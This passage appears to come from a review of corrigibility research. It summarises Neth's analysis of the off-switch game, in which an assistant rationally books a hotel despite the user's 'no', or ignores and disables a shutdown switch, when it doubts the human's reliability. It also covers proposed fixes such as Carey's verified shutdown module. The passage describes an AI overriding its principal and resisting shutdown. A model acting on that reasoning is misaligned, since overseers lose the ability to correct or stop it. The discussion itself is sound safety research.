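In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) returns to a human who knows what she wants but may not communicate it reliably. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking it is worth 40 on average. If he asks, there is a 90% chance that she approves, in which case the hotel is worth 45 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

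If Alice's answer has a probability ε of being wrong, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. Alice might give the wrong answer because she is lying, deceiving herself or speaking over a bad connection. Benavoli and colleagues add that people can seem unreliable without making a mistake. Someone forced to choose between two options they can't compare may choose one today and the other tomorrow, which looks irrational to a robot that assumes complete preferences.

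Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain the value of waiting by analogy with a theorem that free information never makes a rational agent worse off in expectation. Neth points out that the theorem applies to learning an answer and then choosing freely, whereas deferring means doing what the answer says. With an error rate of 2%, Rob would still expect booking to be worth about 2.8 after hearing "no". He has no objection to hearing Alice's answer, but he would book the hotel whatever she said.

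The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to receive information from humans, because it might be misleading. An agent that thinks its own updating might go wrong can have the same preference, and Neth considers this doubt reasonable for any physical machine.

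Rob could be right not to defer if Alice's answers are unreliable. Neth agrees that his choice is rational given his beliefs, but those beliefs might be strange. The approach was appealing because designers wouldn't need to specify exactly what people want. If Rob's obedience depends on his prior, they need to get the prior right instead, which may be just as difficult.

Neth argues that even if such disobedience is very rare, a single case could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and that misleading signals are common. Proofs that an AI will always defer need strong assumptions that real systems may not meet, and weaker assumptions may not be enough to prove much.

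### What happens to the original requirements?

The first two desiderata of Soares and colleagues require an agent to shut down when its button is pressed and not to prevent the press. In the off-switch game, whether a robot meets them depends on its beliefs. A robot that thinks the human is probably making a mistake can have a reason to ignore the switch or disable it. The same is true of the third desideratum, which forbids causing a press, because a robot that expects its action to be harmful and doesn't trust the human to stop it will switch itself off. The game doesn't address the fourth, which concerns sub-agents, because it has none. The usefulness condition remains, but the goal is to do what the human wants rather than to maximise a fixed U<sub>N</sub>.

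In Thorstad's reply to the shutdown theorems, a request to stop changes what the agent expects, so the reply also depends on the agent's beliefs. Nayebi reduces this dependence by rewarding the agent for waiting, whatever it believes about the action.

Carey would keep the robot uncertain about human wishes but not rely on that uncertainty to make it shut down. He proposes a small, separately verified module that monitors for shutdown commands and can override the robot's actions. The robot would need some small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, even if its prior or reward function were wrong. Carey thinks describing such a system within cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is quite feasible, but he doesn't construct one in the paper.
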